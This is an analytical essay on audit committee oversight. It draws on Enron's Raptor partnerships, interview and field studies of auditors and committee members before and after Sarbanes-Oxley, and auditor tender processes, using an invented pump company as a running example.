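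Powers and colleagues calculated that the Raptors provided more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings in the second half of 2000. By the February 2001 review, two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay. Causey and Buy received this figure in a daily report, but apparently neither told the committee. The shortfall grew to about $500 million by March. Enron then transferred more than $800 million of contracts for its own shares to the Raptors to avoid reporting a loss, apparently without telling the board.

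The committee's reviews did not change the partnerships. In September 2001, Andersen withdrew its support for some of the Raptor accounting. In October, Enron announced an after-tax loss of $544 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity.

### Whether misled directors failed

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the directors had ignored more than a dozen warning signs over three years and had "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting. All 13 directors its staff interviewed rejected the Powers Report's criticism of the board. They said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and Enron's lawyers. Winokur told the hearing that nobody could blame directors for failing to fix problems that others had concealed from them.

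Jaedicke quoted the investor Warren Buffett, who had written that an audit committee meeting for a few hours several times a year would not catch anything the outside auditors had missed. This is probably true. But Jaedicke also quoted Buffett's conclusion that the committee's task was therefore to put pressure on the auditors. That does not help Jaedicke's case, because a chair who rarely talked to the auditors between meetings was poorly placed to do this.

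The directors did exercise some oversight. They rejected management's proposal to buy two paper mills in September 2001, and the audit committee had Andersen give a formal opinion on Enron's internal controls, a step Jaedicke said few large companies took. Some warning signs also look more alarming in hindsight than they would have at the time. For example, Enron's revenue jumped from $40 billion to $100 billion in a year, but investors could see that too.

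Powers and Troubh took a middle position, which seems right. They faulted the board for approving the conflict of interest and for examining the deals so lightly afterwards, but not for failing to act on information that others had withheld. The senators' staff also accepted that the directors lacked complete information about the partnerships' owners, deals and profits. But the directors knew that the finance chief was trading with his own employer, which was reason enough not to rely on a two-page list. The two annual reviews were a fairly pure case of ceremonial oversight, since the committee held them on schedule and they had no effect on what management did.

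### What the committee could have found

The committee could have obtained most of the missing information even before Congress strengthened audit committees' powers in 2002. The approval sheets were the easiest to get. When the Powers investigators looked for them, some were missing and others lacked required signatures. The form came with boxes already ticked to show compliance, and some deals had closed before anyone completed the paperwork. An accounting professor reading the twelve sets of papers would probably have noticed within an hour that the controls were not working.

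Fastow's profits were almost as easy to discover. One director, Robert Belfer, received LJM2's prospectus in the post and threw it away unread. It named two of Fastow's subordinates at Enron as fellow principals. In May 2000, Fastow told the finance committee to expect LJM2 to return about 18% on its investments. That October, he presented much higher figures to the partnerships' investors. The Senate subcommittee reports a return of 69%, and Powers and Troubh report a projection of 51%. No director asked to see what the investors had received.

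The finance committee asked the board's compensation committee, on which Jaedicke also sat, to find out what Fastow was earning. The compensation committee's chair, Charles LeMaistre, twice asked Enron's head of compensation about the outside income of all senior executives. He did not name Fastow because he wanted to avoid office gossip. She did not provide the information, and he did not pursue it. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director telephoned Fastow, who said he had received $45 million. The board put him on leave the next day.

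To discover the Raptors' shortfall, the directors would have needed to ask a better question, such as whether each Raptor could pay what it owed. Causey could have lied, but lying in response to a direct question is riskier than leaving a figure out of a presentation. The two investigations differ on Raptor III, which nobody had submitted to the board for approval. The senators' staff thought that the directors might have discovered it by asking why the list showed four Raptors when they knew of three. Powers and Troubh were more forgiving, because the finance committee had reason to think that the later Raptors were essentially copies of the first.

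Andersen's private doubts were the hardest to uncover. The members had given the auditors opportunities to speak, and the auditors had reassured them. The committee might have learned more by asking to see Andersen's own risk rating of Enron or asking which deals its partners had argued about. It could also have sought advice from another firm, but it relied on Andersen's word that it was independent. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit that it was not independent, he said no, and that such an auditor "would not last very long".

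The members' expertise did little good because they rarely looked beyond the evidence that management and Andersen had selected for them. Their formal independence did not make them sceptical. Directors described the board as harmonious, could recall only two votes with any dissent over many years, and said they had trusted the senior executives. The annual reviews existed because the board had allowed one of those executives to profit at Enron's expense, so trust was not enough, even though trusting able colleagues is often sensible.

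Even a careful review of prices might have missed the worst problem. Powers and Troubh observed that the controls were meant to get Enron a fair price, but in some deals it was unclear whether anyone was really buying or selling anything. Jaedicke and Wakeham had the training to recognise this. But management took the first Raptor to the finance committee, in a presentation that listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk. Powers and Troubh thought the board should have sent the proposal to the audit committee for a searching discussion with Andersen.

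They also thought that a conflict of interest requiring so many controls should never have been approved. Most of the directors still disagreed in 2002 and told the Senate subcommittee that they would support a similar arrangement elsewhere if it had proper approvals and controls. Jaedicke testified that another board he served on had considered one, and that he had been prepared to support it.

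## What auditors reported before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Enron's directors never heard what Andersen's partners said about the company among themselves. In 1999 and 2000, while investors still admired Enron, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 36 auditors about audit committees. They reported the results in *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process* (2002). They interviewed auditors again in 2006, four years after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, and a more recent study examines many of the same questions.

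Auditors are useful witnesses because an experienced audit partner has reported to many committees, while most directors have sat on only a few. But partners also want to keep their clients, so they care a great deal about who can replace them. Over the three rounds, auditors described committees that worked harder and knew more, but they still saw management as a major, and often the main, influence on the choice of auditor.

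### Reporting to the committee in 1999 and 2000

The auditors in the first round had regular access to audit committees. According to Brennan and Kirwan, the auditors discussed with members the main items in the audit plan and significant disagreements with management. But they described the meetings as a "reporting action", in which they presented their work and the members did little more than receive it. Members often lacked financial experience. Their questions were basic and not forceful enough to settle a contentious issue with management.

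Several auditors told Cohen and colleagues that the committees they knew were typically ineffective and had too little power. Appointing more accountants helps with a lack of expertise but not much with a lack of power. At the hypothetical pump company, a member who knows nothing about product returns will not ask for the quarterly figures. A retired accountant on the same committee might ask for them but not get them if the finance chief can ignore the request.

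The researchers also asked what auditors understood by corporate governance. The auditors saw management as its primary driver, whereas agency theory treats governance as a check on managers. Their answer makes more sense in light of their work, because they considered governance especially important when deciding whether to accept a client. At that stage, they might reasonably worry more about whether the executives were honest than about a committee that met the auditors two or three times a year.

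Cohen and colleagues observed that governance is unlikely to work if senior managers do not want to "be governed". If this is right, committees before Sarbanes-Oxley were probably strongest at companies with cooperative executives, where shareholders needed them least. Section 301 gave committees authority over the auditor in an attempt to end their dependence on executives' cooperation.

### Busier committees in 2006

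In the second round, reported in *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 audit partners and managers from three of the Big 4 accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The auditors now met audit committees more than six times a year on average, and said that members had become aggressive questioners with more expertise and power. The researchers thought that members had come to see themselves as watchdogs.

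The 22 directors whom Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation* also said that the law had improved the audit committee's monitoring, and they credited its requirements on financial expertise and internal controls. Directors have a reason to praise their own work, so the auditors' agreement is stronger evidence than the directors' testimony alone.

The number of meetings is the weakest part of the evidence. Enron's audit committee had met about twice as often as the committees in the first round, and it did little to protect Enron's shareholders. Sarbanes-Oxley also gave committees and auditors more to discuss, because it required auditors of many listed companies to report on internal controls as well as on the accounts. Some of the extra meetings may have been needed just to cover this work. The change in members' questions is harder to explain this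 way.

The committees may not have caused all of the improvement. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs have had to certify their companies' financial reports personally, and the auditors thought this had made reporting more honest. A finance chief who faces penalties for a false certification may propose a more cautious estimate of returns even if the audit committee is inattentive. Interviews cannot separate this effect from the effect of better questions from the committee.

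The auditors also said they relied more on information about a company's governance when planning and carrying out their audits. This is sensible if the committee really scrutinises management, but dangerous if the committee's confidence comes mostly from the auditor, because each then treats the other as a safeguard. Andersen and Enron's directors had done this with Fastow's partnerships.

Committees' handling of disputes between management and the auditor had changed less, although section 301 had made these disputes their responsibility. About half of the auditors said that discussions with the committee did not help to resolve disputes. Committees were often passive, partly because auditors and managers tried to settle matters before the members heard of them. Wright, one of the researchers, said that many committees would rather oversee disputes than mediate them. A committee that only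 oversees a dispute may learn just that the two sides have agreed, without hearing each side and reaching an independent view as a mediator could.

The figure of one half is weaker evidence against audit committees than it first appears. Many auditors did not call the discussions unhelpful, and in the first round auditors had complained that members' questions were too weak to resolve anything contentious. The figure is also consistent with committees either being useless in disputes or rarely facing them.

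The second round was more discouraging on hiring. Many auditors said management still played a key role in appointing and dismissing them, four years after Congress had given that job to the audit committee. Some said chief executives had become more involved since the law. One auditor thought chief executives were beginning to realise how much an audit firm could affect their business. If so, the reform had an awkward side effect, since making auditors more demanding also gave executives more reason to care which auditor they got.

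The researchers concluded that at least some of the changes may have been "more form than substance". This seems fair for auditor appointments but too harsh for the committees' work as a whole. If members ask harder questions and know enough to judge the answers, that is a real change, even if the chief financial officer still recommends the accounting firm.

### The latest interviews

The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* describes a further round of interviews with 21 US Big 4 partners. The partners averaged 26.8 years of experience, so many had probably started work before Sarbanes-Oxley and could compare the two periods from memory. They generally considered committees more diligent, independent and technically capable than in the past, and reported more frequent informal contact with committee chairs outside meetings.

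Committee chairs have said much the same to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors. In the PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026), they regularly stressed the value of pre-meetings, private sessions and unscheduled conversations with auditors. Several liked it when an audit partner called between meetings to warn them about a new issue or update them on a regulator's inspection.

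The two groups have somewhat different interests, so their agreement makes the increase in contact fairly credible. The effect of this contact is less clear. The chairs said that these conversations built trust and prevented surprises in the formal meeting. A chair who hears of a problem early can ask for more information or change the agenda, but the other members may then have nothing left to decide when they meet.

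Audit committees also still need instruction. They often rely on auditors, whose work they are supposed to judge, to educate them about cybersecurity, where their own expertise is frequently limited. An auditor is a better teacher than a finance chief who wants a particular answer, but committee members still cannot easily tell what the auditor left out.

Stronger committees do not always favour more disclosure. US auditors must now describe critical audit matters, the parts of the audit that called for especially difficult judgment, in their public reports. The requirement has led auditors and committees to talk more, but committees sometimes press for less detailed wording to protect sensitive information. Some of this information, such as the company's position in a lawsuit, may be legitimately confidential. Still, a committee that argues for a vaguer report is using its influence over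 the auditor as management might have.

The partners believed that the chief executive or chief financial officer often still had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor. Auditors typically resolved contentious accounting issues with management before the issues reached the committee. The table compares the three rounds.

| | 1999–2000 | 2006 | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
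| Interviewees | 36 auditors | 30 audit managers and partners | 21 partners |
| Contact with the committee | Two or three meetings a year | More than six meetings a year on average | More frequent informal contact with the chair |
| Members' knowledge | Often too little financial experience | Substantially greater expertise | Greater technical ability, but often limited knowledge of cybersecurity |
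| Members' conduct | Mostly received reports | Active, with aggressive questions | More diligent and independent than in earlier eras |
| Disputes with management | Members' questions too weak to resolve them | About half of auditors found discussions with the committee no help | Typically resolved before reaching the committee |
| Management's influence | Primary driver of governance generally | Still a key driver of auditor appointments, according to many | Often the most actual influence over hiring and firing |

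The top half of the table shows more change than the bottom half. A law can require directors to have financial expertise, and a regulator or stock exchange can check whether they do. Checking who really chose the auditor is much harder, because the committee approves the appointment regardless of whose opinion decided it.

The comparison is only approximate because the researchers did not follow the same auditors over time, and the latest round included only partners, who usually deal with committees more than audit managers do. Some of the reported increase in contact could therefore come from the change in who answered. That change probably does not explain why management's influence persisted, because auditors of different ranks described it many years apart.

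### One company's search for an auditor

Interviews can show that auditors think management chooses them, but not how this happens when the law gives the choice to someone else. In *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013) studied the process at a single company. The company's audit partner was due for rotation, the required change of partner after a fixed number of years, and the company used the occasion to ask accounting firms to bid for the audit. Recent legislation had given the decision to the audit committee.

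Each bidder nevertheless tried to stand out by repeatedly showing how responsive and committed it would be to management, rather than to the committee. Management had significant control over the selection. In the end the committee delegated the decision to management, and the company changed its accounting firm.

Sarbanes-Oxley was supposed to make auditors more independent of management by changing who hired them, but the firms bidding for the company's audit competed to please the executives they would be checking. This was presumably rational. If the firms believed that the executives would decide, they had little to gain from telling the audit committee how firmly they would stand up to management.

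Management can influence such a process without acting improperly. Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process* (2024), which gives the committee chairs' side, describes a tender over which the committee has authority. The committee recommends to the board that the company hold a tender. Management then helps write the request for proposals and the criteria for judging them, and supplies the data the firms use to prepare their bids. Key executives join the committee's meetings with the bidders.

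Each of these steps is reasonable. The finance chief's staff can describe a company's subsidiaries and computer systems to a bidder more easily than a committee of outside directors can. But helping to write the criteria gives the finance chief something very close to agenda control.

Suppose the pump company scores two bidders out of ten. Firm A gets 9 for its working relationship with the company and 5 for its willingness to challenge management, while Firm B gets 6 and 8. Firm A wins by 7.8 to 6.6 if the relationship counts for 70% of the total, but Firm B wins by 7.2 to 6.6 if it counts for 40%. The committee might debate the scores without noticing that the result depends on the weights.

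The timing of a tender also favours management. *The Auditor Selection Process* (Vandennieuwenhuysen, 2024), a doctoral thesis, cites practice guides that put a typical tender at about three months, with preparations that may begin months or years earlier. A committee that meets six times a year would hold only one or two ordinary meetings in those three months. The finance staff are at work every day, so bidders have many more chances to impress them.

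Vandennieuwenhuysen also studied how eight large Dutch companies chose their auditors, using company documents and interviews with managers, committee members and audit partners. The companies ran highly structured processes and followed guides to best practice. Audit firms had issued some of these guides, and so had helped write the rules for choosing among such firms. The companies also used scorecards, but more to make the process look formal than to bind the decision.

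It mattered more whether the auditors and the company's people got on and could work productively together. Management was significantly involved at every step, and the committee's role was limited. Vandennieuwenhuysen interprets this as decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. In the invented example, it would mean that the scores might not decide the outcome even if the committee corrected the weights.

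Later approvals can make the choice of auditor look more independent than it was. Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains that a US audit committee typically recommends that the full board ratify the appointment. Most companies then also ask shareholders to ratify it, although US law does not require this. If the committee just accepted the finance chief's preference, these votes add little independent scrutiny, because the board and shareholders probably know even less about the bidders than the committee does.

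The signature on an engagement letter, which sets out the terms of the audit, is weak evidence of whether the audit committee or management was in charge. The committee's chair may sign the letter, with the chief executive and finance chief acknowledging the terms, or those two executives may sign it and send the committee a copy. Companies have an innocent reason to involve the executives, since these letters commonly set out management's own duties, such as giving the auditors access to records. A committee that interviewed every bidder might still leave the signing to the finance chief.

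### The case for listening to management

The best defence of management's influence is that managers know the auditor's work from dealing with the audit team day to day, while the committee mostly sees the partner and a finished report. The finance staff know whether the junior auditors understood the inventory system and whether the partner was available when a problem arose. Wright gave this as the practical reason committees pay attention to management's judgment.

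Good relations may also improve the audit. Auditors need managers to explain transactions and produce documents, and people tend to explain things better to someone they trust. Vandennieuwenhuysen found that the Dutch companies saw almost no difference in quality between the bidders and did not know how much audit effort they needed. The companies therefore treated a strong working relationship as a sign that a firm would do the job well. He warns that forcing companies to change audit firms, as the European Union does, may damage relationships and lose knowledge of the client. Partners in a study he cites, by Daugherty and colleagues, said they needed two to three years to become fully effective on a new client.

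He also reports some evidence that audits are better when the partner's previous experience matches the client's characteristics. This supports choosing an auditor whose experience, rather than temperament, fits the company. A partner who has audited five other manufacturers may suit the pump company well even if its finance chief finds him annoying. The committee can learn about the partner's past clients without asking the finance chief which partner he prefers.

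The argument from daily contact is also weaker in a tender than in an ordinary year, because managers have watched the current auditor at work but have not seen a new bidder audit their company. At the company that Fiolleau and colleagues studied, the current auditor lost the tender, so managers could learn much more from their experience of the audit about the losing firm than about the winner.

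Even managers who know the auditor's work have a stake in how they describe it. If the finance chief complains that the auditors were slow and argumentative about product returns, the auditors may have been incompetent, or they may have noticed a recent jump in returns. A good audit can feel like bad service to the finance chief. The committee needs to hear the complaint and also ask the auditors what the argument was about.

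Fama and Jensen's split between proposing and ratifying works well for most purchases. The finance chief can recommend a software supplier and let the board approve it. An auditor is different because the company hires the auditor to check the finance chief's work, so it matters who makes the final judgment. If the finance chief chooses the candidates and the criteria, the committee may be able to reject any candidate but have none on the list worth holding out for.

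A committee can address this without running the whole tender itself. Fiolleau, Pomeroy and McCracken (2022) examined how committees evaluate their current auditors. They argue that the older practice mainly tested whether the audit partner could reach agreement with management, which would make an agreeable partner look like a good one. On newer evaluation forms, the committee answers questions about the whole audit team. The answers can reveal surprises and lead to meaningful changes in the resources assigned to the audit.

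That is a modest example of substantive oversight, because the committee's questions change the audit. Committees also appear to have become less interested in cheap audits. Brennan and Kirwan cite a 2011 study by Tremblay and Gendron, which found that committee members resisted the new rules after Enron or followed them superficially, except that they no longer gave priority to bargaining down the audit fee, because they increasingly recognised that the fee affected the quality of the audit. So even members who left the choice of firm to management could have some influence over the firm's work.

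### What auditors can and cannot know

Auditors have only secondhand knowledge of who made a particular decision. They are not present, for example, when a committee discusses in private whether to keep them. They may overestimate management's role because they spend more time with managers. A finance chief might also let them believe that their future depends on him when the committee's chair has already decided to reappoint them.

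Auditors have a reason not to exaggerate management's power. They are paid to be independent, so admitting that the executives they check can get them replaced reflects badly on them. This makes the admission more believable than their praise for the committees that oversee them. But it could also be an excuse, since a partner who has spent months trying to win over a finance chief will find it convenient to think there was no alternative.

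The field studies help because they did not rely only on auditors. Fiolleau and colleagues studied an actual selection, and Vandennieuwenhuysen also heard from managers and committee members. But we cannot tell from one company how often committees delegate the choice, and a company that admits researchers to its tender may be unusual. In most years, a company reappoints its auditor without a tender, and the committee might have more or less influence over that decision than over a tender that management organises.

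The eight Dutch cases make it less likely that Fiolleau's company was an exception. They come from a different legal setting, in which EU rules generally require large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, so these companies could not put off a tender forever. But the two studies are not wholly independent, because Kris Hoang worked on the earlier field study, co-wrote the thesis's literature review and helped Vandennieuwenhuysen with his research. Eight large companies in one country are also too few to support an estimate for the United States.

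However, the auditors' beliefs matter even when they are mistaken. Suppose the pump company pays its auditor $3 million a year, and the audit firm hopes to keep the work for ten more years. The audit partner thinks insisting on a 9% return rate would annoy the finance chief and raise the chance of losing the client by ten percentage points. If dismissal would cost the firm all $30 million in fees, the expected cost of insisting is $3 million. If the partner instead thinks the committee, with the same legal powers, will decide and will not hold the dispute against the firm, the expected cost is close to zero.

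Auditors' testimony is therefore better evidence of whom they will try to please than of who appoints them. They may still refuse to give way, because a partner also has to consider lawsuits, regulatory inspections and professional pride, any of which may outweigh the risk of losing a client. *Auditor Hiring Control*, a working paper on experiments with experienced auditors and preparers of accounts, starts from the observation that managers remain involved in hiring auditors and that it is unclear whether this affects financial reporting.

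A committee that wants auditors to resist management has to convince them that it has authority. Its chair could tell the audit partner early in the year that the committee will decide on reappointment, and that a well-founded dispute with the finance chief will not count against the audit firm. This is easy to say, so the partner might reasonably doubt it. He or she would have more reason to believe it if the committee had once kept an auditor whom the finance chief wanted to replace.

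## What committee members say they do

Audit committee members know things their auditor has to guess, including why they kept or replaced the firm, what they said to each other after the auditor left the room, and whether they had read the papers. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal interviewed 42 members of US audit committees about how they did the job. Many of the members tried to monitor financial reporting effectively and wanted to avoid serving on ceremonial committees, but the researchers found both substantive and ceremonial practices in every part of the committees' work.

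### Six parts of the job

Brennan and Kirwan list the six areas that the interviews covered. One is acceptance and continuance due diligence, the checks a director makes before joining a committee or agreeing to stay on it. The others are how companies choose nominees, how the committee runs its meetings, how it oversees financial reporting, how it oversees the internal and external auditors, and a group of other activities. The examples in the table are invented and apply the study's distinction to the pump company.

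| Area | Substantive practice | Ceremonial practice |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and continuance due diligence | A candidate talks privately to the audit partner and asks why the last member left | A candidate accepts after lunch with the chief executive |
| Selection of nominees | The directors interview people whom the chief executive does not know | The directors approve the chief executive's old friend, who passes the legal tests |
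| Meeting processes | The chair moves product returns to the top of the agenda | The members follow the finance chief's agenda and run out of time |
| Oversight of financial reporting | The members compare last year's estimate of returns with the pumps that came back | The members ask whether the estimate is reasonable and accept a yes |
| Oversight of internal and external audit | The members ask the head of internal audit what the annual plan leaves out | The members approve the plan as the finance chief submitted it |
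| Other activities (here, employee complaints) | The members read a complaint about early shipments and have someone outside finance investigate | The members hear that the hotline received four calls |

Directors largely determine what kind of audit committee a company will have by choosing its members. A candidate who talks to the auditors before joining can turn down a ceremonial committee. This helps the candidate more than shareholders, because the company still has to fill the seat, possibly with someone who asked fewer questions. If conscientious directors avoid the worst committees, interviews with them will not cover those committees.

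The choice of nominees matters because the legal tests of independence hardly cover friendship. Wilbanks, Hermanson and Sharma surveyed 134 US committee members for *Audit Committee Oversight of Fraud Risk*. Members with personal ties to the chief executive said their committees did less about the risk of fraudulent reporting. Friendship may not have caused this, since a member who has known an honest chief executive for 20 years may have good reason to worry less. But a member who has misjudged a friend would also worry less.

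The same meeting practice can be substantive or ceremonial. Tapestry Networks' *Effective audit committee leadership* (2020) quotes a member who sets the agenda with the chief financial officer and the chief accounting officer before each meeting. The committee oversees the work of both executives. The member also described a special relationship with the head of internal audit, through which the member might learn of items that the two executives would rather leave out.

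Another member told CFO magazine that he had called two audit partners about a matter before calling the finance chief. He thought he would probably not have called the partners before Sarbanes-Oxley, when management handled such communications. Calling in that order is useful because the finance chief then has to explain something the member has already heard about from someone else. However, the member said he called the partners to make sure everyone was "in sync", which sounds more like seeking agreement than looking for problems.

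### Why neither theory fits

Beasley and colleagues concluded that neither agency theory nor institutional theory fully explained what they had heard. Agency theory does not easily explain the ceremonial practices, because shareholders gain little from paying for a review that could not change anything. The substantive practices are also hard to explain using institutional theory, because a committee that exists for show has no need to revise an estimate.

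The members' sincerity is mostly consistent with institutional theory. Meyer and Rowan expected people in decoupled organisations to act in good faith and try hard to make things work. A member who prepares carefully and asks questions but never gets a figure changed fits their theory quite well.

Individual committees could mix substantive and ceremonial practices, or the mixture could come from differences between committees. If 21 of the 42 members served on wholly substantive committees and the other 21 on wholly ceremonial ones, the researchers would still have found both kinds of practice in all six areas. Each theory would then describe half of the committees, and researchers would need to explain why a company ended up in one half or the other. If most committees are themselves mixed, researchers need to explain why the same people examine one subject closely and approve the next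 with little scrutiny. Mixed committees seem more likely, because members with a few hours per meeting have to skimp on something, but the finding is consistent with both possibilities.

*Audit Committee Members' Social Identities and Corporate Governance Roles* (Obermire, 2016) describes two other theories. In resource dependence theory, members are management's partners, who help the company with strategy and with getting the resources it needs. In managerial hegemony theory, management controls the committee, which exists only because regulations require it. Resource dependence theory explains some conduct that is neither monitoring nor ceremony, such as a retired banker on the committee helping the finance chief negotiate a loan.

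In a published discussion of the 42 interviews, Yves Gendron called for researchers to use several theories. This is reasonable advice, although with enough theories, any committee will fit one of them. A theory would be more useful if it predicted which practices a particular committee would treat as ceremonial.

### Accounting expertise and date of appointment

Beasley and colleagues found that the 42 members' answers varied with characteristics of the members and their companies. They found especially notable differences between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those who joined their committees before and after Sarbanes-Oxley.

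Sarbanes-Oxley may explain the difference between earlier and later appointees, but length of service may too. Members appointed before the law had generally known the executives for longer by the time of the interviews, which could have made them too trusting or taught them where to look for problems. The two differences may also overlap, because the law made companies disclose whether they had a financial expert on the committee, so later recruits probably knew more accounting on average.

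"Expertise" covers very different careers. Obermire recounts that the SEC first proposed a narrow definition of a financial expert, based on experience preparing or auditing accounts. Many people objected that companies, especially small ones, would struggle to find such directors. The final definition also included people who had analysed or evaluated accounts, or had actively supervised people doing such work. A former audit partner and a former chief executive can therefore both qualify.

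Obermire interviewed 26 committee members and identified four social identities, meaning the parts of people's view of themselves that come from the groups they belong to. These identities came from members' professional experience and appeared to influence how they saw their role, how strongly they identified with the company and its managers, and what judgments they made. She had expected former auditors to lean towards monitoring and former chief executives towards helping with strategy, since former chief executives have faced the same problems as the company's managers.

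Studies disagree on whether accounting expertise produces better accounts. Szerwo (2017) found in *Audit Committee Expertise* that accounting experts did not outperform other financial experts at monitoring financial reporting in the years after Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. Malik (2014), in *Audit Committee Composition and Effectiveness*, describes a study by Dhaliwal and colleagues that also used data from after the law. They found that companies with accounting experts on the committee had better accruals quality, a common measure of how reliable the estimates in the accounts are. The link was stronger when the experts were independent, sat on fewer boards and had served for less time.

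The results may differ because the studies used different measures or covered different years. Another possible explanation is that accounting experts made more difference while they were scarce than after most committees had improved.

### Time spent on internal controls

Interviews about the whole job leave little room for detail on any part of it. Weickgenannt, Hermanson and Sharma concentrated on internal controls in *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021). Their survey of 167 committee members followed a standard framework that divides internal control into five parts:

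- **Control environment:** the standards and attitudes that managers set for everyone else.
- **Risk assessment:** working out what could go wrong with the accounts.
- **Control activities:** the individual checks, such as matching each sale to a shipment.
- **Information and communication:** getting the right data to the people who need it.
- **Monitoring activities:** testing whether the other controls work.

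Committees spent the most time on monitoring activities and the control environment. They spent the least on information and communication and on control activities, which the survey asked about in relation to revenue.

The pump company's problem lies in the two neglected parts. Its sales staff gave distributors more generous terms, and someone needed to tell the people who estimate returns, which is a matter of information and communication. Routinely comparing the estimate with the latest quarter's returns would be a control activity related to revenue. A committee could spend hours on the company's ethics code and internal audit plan without discussing either part.

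This division of time is still defensible. Outside directors should not be matching invoices to shipments, and monitoring is an efficient use of their time if internal auditors test the revenue controls and report honestly. It becomes risky when the finance chief has influenced what the internal auditors test, because the committee then spends most of its time on reports about controls it did not select.

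Committees may also spend time on whatever makes them uneasy. Brennan and Kirwan describe Belgian case studies in which Sarens and colleagues interviewed heads of internal audit and committee chairs at four companies. The committees felt considerable discomfort about the control environment and internal controls, and looked to internal audit for comfort. Following their unease is sensible if members worry about the right things, but nobody at the pump company was worried about distributors' terms.

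*How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* describes the more substantive oversight practices as proactive and the more ceremonial ones as reactive. In an invented example, the pump company plans to replace its sales software in June. A proactive committee asks in March how the company will check that the new system records returns correctly, and has internal audit run both systems side by side for a month. A reactive committee learns in October that the new system missed 3,000 returned pumps and asks management to prevent a recurrence, though it too can truthfully report that it discussed the software with management.

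Older members in the survey reported more extensive oversight, as did those with internal audit experience and those at larger companies or in regulated industries. Certified public accountants (CPAs), who hold the main US accounting licence, reported less, which is some evidence against the view that accountants make better overseers.

CPAs may judge their committees more strictly than other members do. Someone who has spent years testing controls may call a half-hour discussion superficial when a retired marketing executive would call it thorough, so CPAs' committees might be no worse than the others. But members with internal audit experience also know what proper testing looks like, and they reported more oversight. Perhaps some CPAs trust the external auditor, whose methods they know, and see less need for the committee to repeat the auditor's work. The researchers called this part of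 their analysis exploratory, and with so many characteristics to compare, one odd result could easily be due to chance.

### The Canadian field studies

A member's account is more convincing when other people at the same company can contradict it. Gendron, Bédard and Gosselin (2004) and Gendron and Bédard (2006) studied the audit committees of three Canadian listed companies. According to Brennan and Kirwan, each article draws on 22 interviews. The interviewees included committee members and chairs, chief executives, finance chiefs, heads of internal audit, audit partners and company secretaries. Since the number of companies and interviews is the same in both articles, they probably analyze the same evidence.

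The members focused on the accuracy of the financial statements, the wording of financial reports, and the effectiveness of internal controls and the external auditor. They asked challenging questions and assessed the answers. One member described constantly "probing and pushing" the external auditors to make clear that the committee, not management, was in charge of the audit.

Members also thought they had power over management, for example to make managers respond to internal audit's recommendations. Suppose the head of internal audit recommends that the pump company's sales staff stop agreeing special terms by telephone, and the head of sales ignores the advice. If the committee asks about it at every meeting, the head of sales eventually has to comply or explain the refusal to the directors. The committee can do this without understanding the sales contracts, as long as it keeps a list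 of recommendations and goes through it.

Much of this resembles what Spira heard in Britain. The Canadian researchers described an "ask the right question" game and thought the meetings were meant to make members comfortable. Yet the 2004 article concluded that the meetings were "not mere rituals", and the 2006 article rejected institutional theory because the researchers did not think audit committees were empty rituals.

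The two sides disagree more about what comfort means than about what happens in meetings. Members may become comfortable because they tested an answer and found it sound, or because somebody they like told them not to worry. Spira emphasised soothing replies, while the Canadian researchers looked at the criteria members used to judge what they heard. The search for comfort is a form of scrutiny if members sometimes remain uncomfortable and demand more, but a ritual if every meeting ends in comfort regardless of the answers. At Runic, members refused to approve management's compromise over the guarantees, which suggests that members sometimes leave unsatisfied.

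The 2006 article found that whether people came to regard a committee as effective depended on their reflections about its meetings, including the members' backgrounds and some ceremonial features as well as the substance of the work. A well-run meeting with distinguished members may leave those who attended with a higher opinion of the committee than its decisions deserve, in which case their accounts of its effectiveness are sincere but unreliable.

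The 2004 article studies "effective" audit committees (the quotation marks are in the original). Finding substantive meetings at three such committees is enough to refute the claim that all meetings are rituals, but it doesn't show that substantive meetings are typical, even in Canada.

Later interviews with Canadian members were less encouraging. Smith School of Business' *The Illusion of Control at the Heart of Auditing* describes research by Bertrand Malsch and Oriane Couchoux, who spoke to committee members at listed companies. Many did not think they had the financial and accounting knowledge to deal with modern reporting and audits. They deferred to management and the external auditor, and doubted they could do much to improve the result. Malsch and Couchoux argue that audit partners are unlikely to talk openly with members who have disengaged from the technical side.

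They also found members reluctant to approve higher fees for the extra audit work that regulators demand. Tremblay and Gendron had found in 2011 that bargaining down the fee was no longer a priority for Canadian members. The findings are compatible, because a member can stop pressing for a lower fee and still object to a higher one. But Tremblay and Gendron interviewed only ten people, so their evidence that members' priorities had changed is not strong.

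Malsch thinks the vast majority of Canadian audit committees act in good faith and do a good job. He worries more about the gap between what is promised in regulation and what committees can realistically achieve. His view that they do a good job is hard to reconcile with members following the people they oversee, unless the standard for a good job is fairly low.

### An experiment with a disputed correction

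Interviewers ask members what they usually do, but an experimenter can give many members the same dispute and see which side they take. In *Audit Committee Member Support for Proposed Audit Adjustments* (2008), DeZoort, Hermanson and Houston compared the responses of 372 members of US audit committees. Of these, 131 had taken part in an earlier experiment before Sarbanes-Oxley, and the researchers tested the other 241 afterwards. Members reported how strongly they supported a correction to the accounts that the external auditor had proposed. At the pump company, this would be like asking members whether they backed the audit partner's proposal to cut revenue from $192 million to $182 million.

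Support for the correction was significantly higher after the law. According to Malik, members' support for the auditor in the earlier experiment often depended on circumstances, such as whether the correction affected annual or quarterly accounts. The later group felt more responsible for resolving the issue and thought committee members had more expertise to evaluate it. They were also more concerned about accuracy and saw more need for conservative reporting, which means avoiding figures that might prove too optimistic.

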